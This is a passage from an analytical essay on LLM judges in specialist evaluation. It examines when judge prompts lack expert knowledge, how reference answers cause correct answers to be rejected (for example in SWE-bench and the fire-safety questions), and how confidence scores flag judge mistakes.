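If two situations call for different verdicts, the judge's input must differ between them. The two law firms with opposite preferences about citations don't meet this condition. The chicken question does, even though the prompt omits the holding time, because poultry needs the same holding time in every kitchen and a model can learn the figure in training. A better model can therefore fill a gap in the prompt when the missing information is the same for everyone, but not when it varies from one firm or patient to the next.

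| Problem | An expert adds the information to the prompt | A better model reads the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the prompt nor the model contains a general fact | Should help | Helps if the new model has learned the fact |
| The prompt omits a local convention or a detail of the case | Should help | Improves the guess at most |
| The model has the fact but doesn't use it | May help | May help |
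| The model cannot apply what the prompt already states | Makes little difference | May help |

In the first row, the knowledge is absent from both the prompt and the model, and either remedy could work. The other rows are easier to tell apart, as long as someone tries both remedies on the same answers.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Before their study of how experts write criteria, Szymanski and colleagues compared expert and LLM judgments in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of LLM-written answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an expert persona prompt, which told it to act as an expert in the field. The experts and GPT-4 also explained their choices.

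| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| Between experts and the judge, ordinary prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Between experts and the judge, expert persona | 68% | 64% |

Lay users agreed with the judge 80% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 76% with the persona, more often than the experts did. The explanations suggest why. Experts objected to advice that could harm someone and to answers that would overload an anxious client with information. The GPT-4 judge tended to praise detail, so it could rate a long answer as thorough when a psychologist would find it unhelpful.

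Telling the judge to act as a dietitian gives it no knowledge of dietetics, so if this persona improves the verdicts, the model must already have had some of the knowledge it needed. But agreement with experts rose by only 4 percentage points in each field. All six of the judge's agreement rates are multiples of 4, and one question in 25 is worth 4 points, so if the researchers counted agreement question by question, it rose by one question in each field. That gain could easily be chance, because agreement on 16 of 25 questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Agreement with lay users fell, which fits the idea that the persona moved GPT-4 towards expert standards, but that fall may also be only one question.

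The study also reports agreement on separate aspects of the answers, but these figures come from even fewer comparisons. One or two verdicts can change them considerably, so they can't reliably show which kinds of expertise GPT-4 lacked.

A weak persona effect doesn't prove that the knowledge was absent from the model. GPT-4 could probably have explained, if asked, that a long list of advice may overwhelm an anxious person. But it seems to have had no reason to count this against an answer, and "act as an expert" doesn't supply one. GPT-4 may have missed some of the harmful advice because it lacked the clinical facts needed to recognise it. Adding the experts' own objections to the prompt and having GPT-4 judge new pairs would have helped test whether the prompt was the problem. Without that comparison, the explanations suggest that the psychologists' concern about overload was missing from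 the prompt, but they don't show whether GPT-4 missed the harmful advice because of the prompt or because of gaps in its own knowledge.

### An instructor's private rubric

University instructors often don't tell students everything they want. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used this gap to test whether models could grade by standards missing from their prompt. The essays came from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students had to suppose that a higher minimum wage in San Francisco was pushing firms towards automation, and write a persuasive letter against either taxing or banning automation.

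The public rubric covered, in general terms, whether the letter identified and defined the relevant concepts, connected the markets correctly and suited its audience. Instructors also had a private rubric of 20 items, such as whether the letter identified a minimum wage as a price floor and whether it covered all three markets (labour, automation and final goods). The models received the public rubric and the syllabus, and wrote feedback on 100 letters. The researchers then converted the models' and instructors' feedback into a yes or no for each private item, where "yes" meant that the letter had a problem on that item.

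Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the 11 models, with an average F1 of 35.0 out of 100. Its precision was 75.7, so the instructor had also reported about three quarters of the problems it reported. Its recall was 32.7, so it missed about two thirds of the problems the instructor reported. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with a precision of 70.4 and a recall of 28.9.

One would expect this pattern if the prompt had left out the standard. Sixteen of the 20 private items concern something missing from the essay, and a grader who doesn't know that the instructor expected a point has little reason to notice that the essay leaves it out. The models' knowledge surely included the fact that a minimum wage is a price floor, but a persuasive letter can read well without saying so, and only the instructor had decided that the omission was a fault.

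Other items depend more on skill. In the sample feedback, the instructor corrects a student who confused a fall in demand for labour with a fall in the quantity demanded, a distinction that any economics textbook explains. A judge that missed this error would have failed to use knowledge it had. Ruan and colleagues leave the essay task out of their analysis of skills and difficulty, so the overall score doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

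The instructors' feedback is also an imperfect standard. If an instructor noticed a problem but didn't write it down, a model that correctly pointed it out would look wrong. The researchers chose the essays with the longest feedback, which probably reduces this effect but makes the sample unusual. One private item looks like a mistake because it requires the letter to state that firms' production costs fall after the minimum wage rises, while in two other items and the sample feedback, input prices rise. A model with more knowledge of economics would be less likely to agree with that item.

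Ruan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write its own checklists for three other tasks. These had about as many items as the human-written checklists but left out important ones, such as a molecule's conjugate acid and base. For a summary of a legal case, GPT-4o proposed checking whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which a reader couldn't tell from the text. So GPT-4o didn't reliably recall the standards even when listing criteria was its only task. GPT-5.6 Sol later proposed most of the criteria in lawyers' rubrics, which suggests that newer models may infer more of a private rubric than these 11 did.

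### The same judge with and without the missing information

The clearest way to test whether knowledge is missing from the prompt is to add it while keeping the model fixed. Reference answers helped GPT-4o in Krumdick and colleagues' study, and physicians' specific criteria led GPT-4.1 to flag claims in answers it had passed under a general criterion.

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho also varied the judge, using three models, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On LLM-AggreFact, where human labels show whether a source document supports each claim, the judges achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Adding the document raised accuracy by about 0.2, compared with a difference of about 0.02 at most between judges.

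One of their examples shows why capability helped so little. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replied that its sources didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the sources, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

The result strongly supports the view that the missing knowledge is absent from the prompt, though the design partly guarantees this, because a model can't know what a particular document says unless the document was in its training data or is in the prompt. The experiment is therefore a good guide to errors caused by missing case files or patient records. It is a weaker guide to the knowledge a psychologist has built up in practice, some of which textbooks describe and a model may have learned.

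Another of their experiments separated the effects of different inputs. Including the source document accounted for the whole gain in finding real errors, raising the share found by about 32 percentage points. Stating the task's requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. If specialist grading works the same way, missing facts will mostly cause false acceptances, and missing conventions will mostly cause false rejections. A developer could then count the two kinds of error to get a first hint of what the prompt lacks.

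Adding more text does not always help. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found almost as many errors as with the whole source. An expert may therefore help a judge more by supplying the one relevant paragraph of a guideline than by supplying the entire guideline.

Kumar and colleagues recorded numerical predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets. Most of the numerical predictions from the theory failed. The condition at the start of this section is still useful for deciding what information a judge needs, but it doesn't predict how much each addition will help.

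### When the prompt already states the standard

A judge can grade badly even with the full standard in its prompt, so missing information isn't the only problem. In the Polish procurement exam, the judge gave high marks to failing submissions despite having the correct legal analysis in its prompt. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the committee found "cardinal errors" in the submissions and warned that such a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The model probably couldn't apply the analysis it was given.

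A missing convention could also have contributed. The committee thought the work was bad enough to disqualify, so a single fundamental error may have outweighed everything the submission did well. A judge that noticed the error but deducted only a few points would have needed a line in the prompt about how severely to penalize it, while a judge that overlooked the error would have needed to be more capable. The scores alone don't show which happened, but adding a sentence about disqualifying errors to the prompt would be an easy way to find out.

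A full rubric also has limits in writing tasks. Ruan and colleagues had models draft the statement of facts for appeals in child-welfare cases, which experts assess on 41 points. With a general prompt, GPT-4o's F1 was 6.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 7.9. Adding the complete rubric to the prompt raised the scores to 32.5 and 28.6. The general prompt had clearly left out much of what the lawyers wanted, but both models still did poorly when given every requirement.

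The average case file was larger than GPT-4o's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so GPT-4o couldn't read the longest files in full. Gemini's window could hold the average file several times over, so truncation doesn't explain most of Gemini's failures. Finding the relevant facts in hundreds of pages is a different skill from grading, and a judge that receives a short answer and a rubric has an easier job. Still, the result suggests that giving a model a complete list of requirements doesn't make it able to meet them.

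In another part of the benchmark, closer to grading, models assessed a biology student's latest reply to a tutor and wrote feedback. The prompt gave detailed rules about when to point out a mistake directly and when only to hint at it. With the same instructions, GPT-4o's F1 was 56.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 30.4, whereas Claude had done slightly better than GPT-4o on the economics essays. So the choice of model can also matter a great deal when the prompt spells out the rules, and which model is better may depend on the kind of grading.

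*DTScribe* (2026) describes a system for reporting on digital twins, which are software models of physical equipment. The system's developers wrote a judge prompt to capture the qualities they wanted, but found that the judge's existing knowledge still limited its grasp of technical terms and relationships. They also suspected that it favoured polished writing. Because the model ran with fixed settings, it produced "stable yet misaligned evaluations", so a judge that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating the same mistake. The developers expect more capable models to reduce the problem, but they also see room to experiment with the prompt. These findings fit the fourth row of the table but do not rule out the second.

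Writing a standard down can also omit part of it. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark on legal briefs, drew on published guides to writing briefs and gave o3-mini a prompt with detailed descriptions of each score. Like clinical guidelines, such guides may leave out what experienced practitioners notice. The researchers compared the judge with domain experts in small studies, which is the right check. But some raters gave generic or irrelevant justifications, and the researchers suspected that they might be using AI tools. If so, high agreement could mean that one model agrees with another, and the comparison would no longer show what either the prompt or the model lacks.

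### Changing the model and the prompt together

Oil companies keep daily drilling reports, terse notes on what happened in a well and at what depth. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop), Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues used LLM judges to compare machine-written report sentences with human-written references. In their example, the reference describes lowering equipment from 6,213 to 6,401 feet, while the machine-written sentence gives 6,250 to 6,350 feet and a different hole size. An expert has to decide how much these differences matter.

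The researchers gave judges of different sizes three kinds of instructions.

- A simple prompt asked for one overall score.
- A detailed prompt listed eight criteria with weights, and the judge combined them into a score from 0 to 10. Half the weight was on whether the main operation matched. Another 6.25% was for remaining details such as fluid losses or a tight hole.
- The third version used the same criteria, but a program calculated the total, so that the judge didn't have to do the arithmetic.

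The scoring weights are a convention, so a model could know everything about drilling and still not know that these experts wanted the main operation to count for half.

Benzine and colleagues report that only models with at least 70 billion parameters tracked the domain's requirements effectively. Instructions distilled from expert annotators did better than minimal prompts, and their advantage grew with model size. In small models, the detailed prompts could "amplify noise", because errors in applying each criterion carried into the score. According to the abstract of *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, small judges failed to follow numbers and terminology even with the extra structure, but the prompt and the method of combining scores still greatly affected reliability.

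Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one change depends on the other. Some made-up correlations with expert scores show how to measure it.

| | Simple prompt | Expert prompt | Effect of the expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Large judge | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |

The interaction is 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. It would be zero if the expert prompt helped both judges equally.

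This kind of interaction counts against both simple explanations. The detailed prompt would have corrected the small judges if they had lacked only the experts' instructions, and would have added little for the large judges if they had already known what the experts wanted. The small judges seem to belong in the fourth row of the table, because they couldn't apply what they read, and the large ones in the second, because they could apply the convention once they had read it.

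This may also explain why Kumar and colleagues found so little difference between judges. All three were probably capable enough to compare a claim with a document, so using a more expensive model made little difference. The drilling study included models below that level. A developer with a very small judge should therefore try a larger one before asking experts for detailed criteria, while a developer who already has a strong judge will probably gain more from the experts' criteria.

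The drilling study doesn't show that expert content caused the whole improvement. The detailed prompts also divided grading into smaller steps, which might have helped a large model whatever the criteria were. To check this, the researchers could have included a prompt with eight weighted criteria written by someone who knew nothing about drilling. The judges also had a correct reference sentence in every condition, so the study tests their use of conventions and technical language more than their knowledge of drilling facts.

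### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would cross several models with several prompts on the same specialist answers.

1. Experts grade a large set of answers, including many unusual ones, and explain their verdicts. The researchers keep only the answers on which the experts agree.
2. Using half of these answers, the experts write down the facts and conventions they relied on. The other half is for testing, so the experts can't simply write the correct verdicts into the prompt.
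3. A weaker and a stronger model grade every test answer with each of six prompts: a short prompt, an expert persona, generic criteria as long and as structured as the experts' own, the experts' facts, their conventions, and both together.
4. The researchers also ask each model about the relevant facts separately, without showing it an answer to grade. For the chicken question, they would ask how long lean poultry needs at 145°F.

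Step 4 distinguishes a missing fact from an unused one. If the model gives the right holding time when asked but accepts the four-minute answer when judging, it had the fact and didn't use it. If the stronger model gets a verdict wrong with the short prompt but right with the experts' conventions, the prompt was at fault. If the weaker model fails with every prompt and the stronger one succeeds once it has the experts' notes, both the prompt and the weaker model were at fault. The generic criteria show how much of any gain comes from structure alone.

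Such a study would have to be much larger than the one with dietitians and psychologists. Suppose a new prompt moves 7% of all verdicts towards the experts and 3% away. Researchers would need about 490 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this net gain of 4 percentage points. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take more answers. Detecting larger effects, like that of the source documents in Kumar and colleagues' work, would take far fewer.

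A smaller version could use the economics essays, which already have a private rubric. Ruan and colleagues keep the essays private, so they or the course's instructors would have to run it. They could add ten of the 20 private rubric items to the prompt and score the judge separately on the ten it had seen and the ten it hadn't. If it improved only on the items it had seen, the prompt would have to state each expectation individually. If it also improved on the others, that would suggest that a few examples of what the instructor wants help the model infer the rest. Running a current model with only the public rubric would then show how much it can infer without those examples.

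## What happens to correct answers the judge prompt left out

A judge prompt usually includes a reference answer, meant as one example of a correct answer. The judge may treat it as the only correct answer and fail any answer that differs in substance, including correct ones. These false rejections lower a system's score. They can also cause systems to be ranked in the wrong order, because some systems give unusual correct answers more often than others.

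### Correct answers that exact matching missed

Before LLM judges existed, grading programs also rejected correct answers. They graded factual questions by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it appears on a list of references, ignoring differences in capital letters, punctuation and articles. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo et al., 2023) reports a manual check of this method on 301 general-knowledge questions. Twelve systems had given 1,490 different answers, and 493 were correct but matched nothing on the lists. For example, the list for a question about a former name of Beijing included Peking but not Jicheng, which is also correct.

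Exact match underrated language models the most, because they tend to answer in sentences. InstructGPT, an early model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by exact match but 71.4% when the researchers graded its answers themselves. When its prompt included 64 example questions and answers, it ranked eleventh of the 12 systems by exact match and first by human grading.

LLM judges handle differences in wording much better than exact match does. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as a judge, its ranking of the systems correlated at 0.75 with the human ranking, compared with 0.23 for exact match. But Jicheng is a different name from Peking, not another spelling of it. To accept it, a judge needs a fact that the reference doesn't contain, and its prompt has to allow it to use that fact.

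### How a reference becomes a list of what is allowed

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, give an example in which the reference was out of date.

1. A dataset lists the acceptable answers to "What is the largest city in Ohio?" as Cleveland and several variants, including a misspelling. Columbus has since overtaken Cleveland.
2. The judge prompt presents this list as the evidence and tells the judge to use nothing else. It also tells the judge to accept true alternative answers, and not to assume that something is false because the evidence doesn't mention it.
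3. A system answers that the largest city in Ohio is Columbus.
4. The judge compares this with the list. Columbus is not another name for Cleveland, and a state has only one largest city, so the list seems to contradict the answer.
5. The judge could return the answer for review, but it gives a 0. The program records a mistake by the system.

The fourth step is a guess at the judge's reasoning, but it would explain why the instruction to accept alternatives didn't help. The judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could probably have identified the larger city, but its prompt had ruled out using that knowledge.

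A reference can also be correct but too specific. When asked where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, one system answered Melbourne. The judge marked this wrong because the list gave only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne.

### Judges that inherit the gaps in their references

To measure how often this happens, Feng and colleagues took 998 answers from the dataset behind *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), which had already reported that LLM judges often misjudge correct answers. Three LLM judges, all running on the same model, graded each answer using the reference list. One gave a pass or fail, another a grade on a five-point scale, and the third any score from 0 to 1. The researchers locked the scores before anyone labelled the answers. Two annotators then looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the references, and a third annotator settled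 their disagreements.

| Grader | Credit lost on correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| The three LLM judges | 16% to 20% | 3% to 7% |
| FactForm, the researchers' own grader | 8% | 7% |

The LLM judges denied credit to correct answers far more often than they gave credit to wrong ones. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because about half the sampled answers had been labeled wrong by comparison with the dataset's reference answers. Roughly 30% of those answers were correct by the annotators' standard.

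The researchers isolated the cause earlier in the study. While developing their grader, they found 26 correct answers that the references had missed. LLM judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges given facts retrieved from outside the references scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Averaging a judge's scores over several runs doesn't correct its error on an answer the prompt left out. That error has a constant part and a part that varies from run to run. Averaging R independent runs divides the typical size of the varying part by √R but doesn't change the constant part. Suppose a judge gives a correct answer 0.3 on average, and its scores typically vary by 0.2 from run to run. Over 16 runs, the average typically varies by only 0.05, but it stays close to 0.3. Averaging across different judges has the same limit if they all rely on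 the same incomplete reference. This last point is inferred from the arithmetic, as the researchers did not test a panel of different models.

### Looking up the facts before rejecting an answer

FactForm, the proposed remedy, passes an answer that matches the reference but doesn't fail one just for differing from it. A model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches using only the question, so the answer can't influence what they find. It condenses the results into a short factual note. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score.

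An answer that matches a reference gets 1. For any other answer, the program gives 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, the judge rates the answer from its own knowledge, and the program gives 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect". A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter of its value. The judge's overall estimate that the answer is correct makes up the remaining tenth of the final score.

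The notes account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers ran the form without them, correct answers lost 11.5% of their credit, up from 8% but still well below the 16% to 20% they lost with the reference-only judges. Much of the gain seems to come from letting the judge use information from its training.

FactForm costs about four times as much per answer, and a poorly worded note can make it accept a mistake. One system was asked which number on the Beaufort scale means a gale and answered 9 instead of 8. FactForm passed the answer because the note described gales as covering both numbers. The simple pass-or-fail judge was more accurate on answers that the references had marked correct, so FactForm's extra work is hard to justify when a reference list is complete and current.

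The advantage also depended on the judge model. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to grade 8% to 13% of all the answers when it had only the references. On the labelled answers that Terra graded under every method, FactForm was no more accurate overall than the reference-only judges. A judge that declines because of a gap in its references avoids a false rejection, but someone still has to grade the answer.

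All this evidence concerns short factual questions that Wikipedia can often settle, and the annotators were volunteers the researchers knew. Looking up answers would help less in checking a dietitian's or a lawyer's judgment, since you can't look up in an encyclopedia whether advice suits a particular client.

### Questions about Korean fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* tested a judge on more specialised questions, which members of the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. The agency's official answers served as references. GPT-4o wrote new answers and also judged them. Its judge prompt required a 1 if the answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and a 0 otherwise. The judge could not give reasons or report that it was unsure.

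The two authors who checked the judge's verdicts had no specialised legal expertise, but they agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88).

| | Raters accept | Raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge made 12 false rejections for every false acceptance. The researchers attribute many of the false rejections to the judge treating short official answers as the absolute standard and marking down answers that contained more detail.

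In the paper's example, someone asks whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can go without fire detectors. The official answer is that the ramp may be exempt as a place where outside air flows in, and that the questioner should consult the local fire station. GPT-4o listed all eight exemptions in the technical standard, including the one for outside air. The judge rejected this answer, although the raters accepted it. A fire officer might well have agreed with the judge, because the questioner can't tell which exemption covers the ramp from a list that also includes bathrooms and foundries.

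The study's example of a false acceptance is also doubtful. GPT-4o advised a military unit to ask the fire service about an inspection date, while the official answer named the Ministry of National Defense. The accompanying comment defends GPT-4o's advice and criticises the judge for requiring the ministry's name, even though the judge accepted the answer. Given examples like these, the figures support the claim that the judge was stricter than the raters more strongly than the claim that it was wrong in 10.8% of cases.

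### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

If the raters' verdicts are right, 61.2 + 10.8 = 72.0% of the answers were correct. The judge passed 61.2 + 0.9 = 62.1%, so it understated the share of correct answers by about ten percentage points.

A developer can correct for this after measuring how often the judge makes each kind of error. Let p be the true share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge passes some correct answers and a few wrong ones, so the pass rate it reports is

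r = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

and solving for p gives

p = (r + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1).

In the fire-safety study, a is 61.2 ÷ 72.0 = 0.85 and b is 27.1 ÷ 28.0 = 0.968. The corrected pass rate is therefore (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 ÷ 0.818, or 72%.

The formula had to return 72% here because a and b came from the same answers. It is useful when people grade a sample and the judge grades thousands more, but the sample has to be large enough. If a came from only 100 correct answers, its margin of error would put it between about 0.78 and 0.92, and the corrected pass rate could be between 66% and 79%.

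### A better system can rank lower

Suppose a second system answers 80% of the same questions correctly, but often with answers the references don't include. For both systems in this invented comparison, the judge accepts 90% of familiar correct answers and 40% of unusual ones, and rejects 96.8% of wrong answers.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 72% | 80% |
| Share of the correct answers that are unusual | 10% | 40% |
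| Share of the correct answers that the judge accepts | 85% | 70% |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 62% | 57% |
| Pass rate corrected with System 1's error rates | 72% | 65% |

System 2 scores about five points lower even though it is eight points better. Grading more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The correction doesn't restore the right order, because it assumes that the judge accepts 85% of System 2's correct answers. Fixing this requires measuring *a*, the share of correct answers the judge accepts, separately for each system. In this example, the judge's scores put the systems in the wrong order once more than about 26% of System 2's correct answers are unusual.

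Correct answers missing from the judge prompt could have affected a comparison in *Beyond Case Law*. Given all the relevant documents, two small models, Exaone 3.5 7.8B and Qwen3-8B, did about equally well on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions (82% and 79%). On the open questions, the judge passed 47% of Exaone's answers but only 18% of Qwen's. The two sets had different questions, and Qwen may write worse answers. But the raters checked the judge only on GPT-4o's answers, so the study doesn't show how many of Qwen's rejected answers were correct.

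False rejections can also distort other decisions. Some systems report a confidence for each answer, and the developer withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Feng and colleagues used exact-match grades to choose rules for adjusting these confidences. On the test answers, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so it favoured rules that set confidence too low. At a threshold of 80%, the chosen rules let through 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidences, and blocked only 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the harm was much smaller and may have been due to chance. The reference-only LLM judges favoured the right rule on the first set but not on the fresh one.

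### Proofs that take an unexpected route

A mathematical proof is correct if every step follows, whichever method it uses. For example, to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, a reference solution might factorise the expression into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). These are three consecutive numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. Another solver could substitute each possible remainder from dividing n by 6 (0 to 5) into the expression, which gives 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all divisible by 6. Experts can confirm that both proofs are complete, but a marking guide that awards points only for the factorisation would give the second proof none, because it has no criterion for that method.

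Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a proof grader for IMO-Bench, a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the problem, the solution to grade, a reference solution and specific marking guidelines. Human experts graded the same 840 solutions from 14 models on a scale from 0 to 7. The grader's average grades for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones.

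Even so, the grader was sometimes "overly punitive for unconventional yet correct solutions", and it missed some high-level logical errors. Luong and colleagues don't report how often either happened. They recommend using the grader alongside human checking and based their own main results on human grades.

As in *SciEx*, the models differed so much in ability that the correlations could be high even if the judge made many such errors. On 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was lower, at 0.87. This could be because the internal systems were closer in ability or because they found more unconventional proofs, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

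A single false rejection can change the ranking when models have close scores. The harder set has 30 problems worth 7 points each, or 210 in total. In the grader's simplified scheme, a correct proof gets 7 points and a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1. If the grader mistakes a correct proof for a mostly incorrect one, the model loses 6 points, or 2.9% of the total. Human experts' scores for o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 20.5% to 17.6%, so one such mistake would have moved o3 from first in this group to tied for last.

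Removing the reference solution may not solve the problem. In a separate test, models without a reference or guidelines sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size. The best model, o3, chose the right category only 54% of the time. This result can't be compared directly with the correlations, which smooth out errors on single proofs, but it suggests that these models needed help to recognise a correct proof. A better prompt might keep the reference and tell the grader to check an unfamiliar argument step by step before comparing it with anything.

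### Software tests that reject working programs

Automatic software tests give an idea of how many correct answers can still be rejected after careful preparation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real fault or request in a public project. A model reads the description and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024, partly to remove tests that rejected correct solutions.

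OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description.

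One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original developer had written a function called `get_annotation` for this, and the tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions that name. A program that does the job with a differently named function fails before the tests check what it does.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. If none of those tasks could be passed fairly, a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in the flawed tasks.

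These flaws also favour models that have memorised the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release notes. A model that wasn't trained on those notes could have written equally good code and failed. A reference answer in a judge prompt could similarly favour systems that were trained on that answer.

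OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact class names the original developers had used.

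The second audit also found the opposite fault, tests that checked so little that incomplete programs could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% were sound, so at least ten points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Correcting only for false rejections would have raised a score that was already partly undeserved.

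OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable way of making it. Many reference answers were also written for another purpose, such as official replies meant to answer one person's question rather than serve as a marking scheme. Engineers can trace why a test failed, for example from an error message naming the missing function, whereas the fire-safety judge returned only a 0.

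### Where false rejections are most common

Judges reject correct answers least often when each question has one short, definite answer. Luong and colleagues also built a grader for 400 olympiad problems of this kind, and it rejected only 8 of 525 correct answers (1.5%). It had to accept, for example, "all real numbers except −4" where the reference used notation for two intervals. The mathematicians had reworked some of the problems beforehand so that each had one clear answer, which removed most of the ambiguity.

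In the fire-safety study, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted. The studies used different models and standards, so the tenfold difference is only a rough comparison. But a higher rate is consistent with the fire-safety task, because a correct answer about fire detectors can be broader, narrower or more cautious than the official one.

A judge is most likely to mark a correct answer wrong when good answers differ in substance and the prompt shows only one of them, as can happen with proofs, legal arguments, program designs and professional advice. If the answer to a question changes over time, the risk grows as the reference ages, even if the reference was complete when written. Systems that know more than the reference's author are also at a disadvantage because they are more likely to find a method or fact that the author missed.

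A prompt author can catch some omissions early by asking two experts to write reference answers separately. If the answers differ in substance but each expert accepts the other's, a judge given only one answer is likely to reject responses that resemble the other.

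## Whether a judge's mistakes on edge cases can be caught

Experts can't check every verdict an LLM judge gives, because that would take as long as grading the answers without the judge. Developers look instead for signs that a particular verdict is likely wrong. They usually rely on three safeguards, each of which works only under a certain condition.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Condition |
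|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Distrusts verdicts with low confidence | The judge is less confident when it is wrong |
| Second judge or panel | Looks for disagreement, or takes the majority verdict | The judges make different mistakes |
| Referral to an expert | Sends some answers to a person | The wrong verdicts are among those sent |

Developers tend to refer an answer to an expert when the judge is unsure or the judges disagree, so referral often depends on the other two safeguards. An edge case can get past all three. A judge may confidently reject the chicken answer that gives 145°F for ten minutes, because the reference gives 165°F. If a second judge with the same prompt rejects it just as confidently, the developer gets no signal to ask an expert.

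### How well confidence identified mistakes

In their September 2026 study, which they extended in October, Rao and Callison-Burch tested confidence scores and second judges. They assembled nine datasets, which they call panels, from seven benchmarks that people had already graded. These cover chemistry exam answers, health advice, learners' essays, chatbot dialogues and answers to general questions. Every judge graded the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Two datasets have yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly use ordered levels.

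The LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their companies' cheaper ranges. The researchers compared them with two classifier-like models, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev. These models write no explanation. They return a probability for each permitted verdict, along with a confidence score or a probability that can serve as one. Because they work so differently from LLM judges, they might make different mistakes.

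Jev was about as accurate as the LLM judges. It was significantly better in four of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in another four. The LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev.

On most datasets, Jev was wrong less often when it was more confident. When it graded single chatbot replies, 63% of its verdicts with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.5 were wrong, compared with 23% of those above 0.75. On the essays, where it made the most mistakes, the error rates for those two ranges were 86% and 87%, so its confidence didn't help identify which verdicts were wrong.

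A standard measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means confidence is no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. Jev scored between 57% and 70% on six of the seven datasets with ordered levels, and 49% on the essays. The Decider scored between 60% and 78% on the same six, and 52% on the essays.

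Even when the score for a whole dataset is good, a judge's confidence can also be a poor guide to its mistakes on a single criterion. Jev scored 70% on answers to general questions but only 41% on the criterion for factual accuracy, which means its wrong verdicts there tended to be more confident than its correct ones.

### Confident mistakes that other judges repeated

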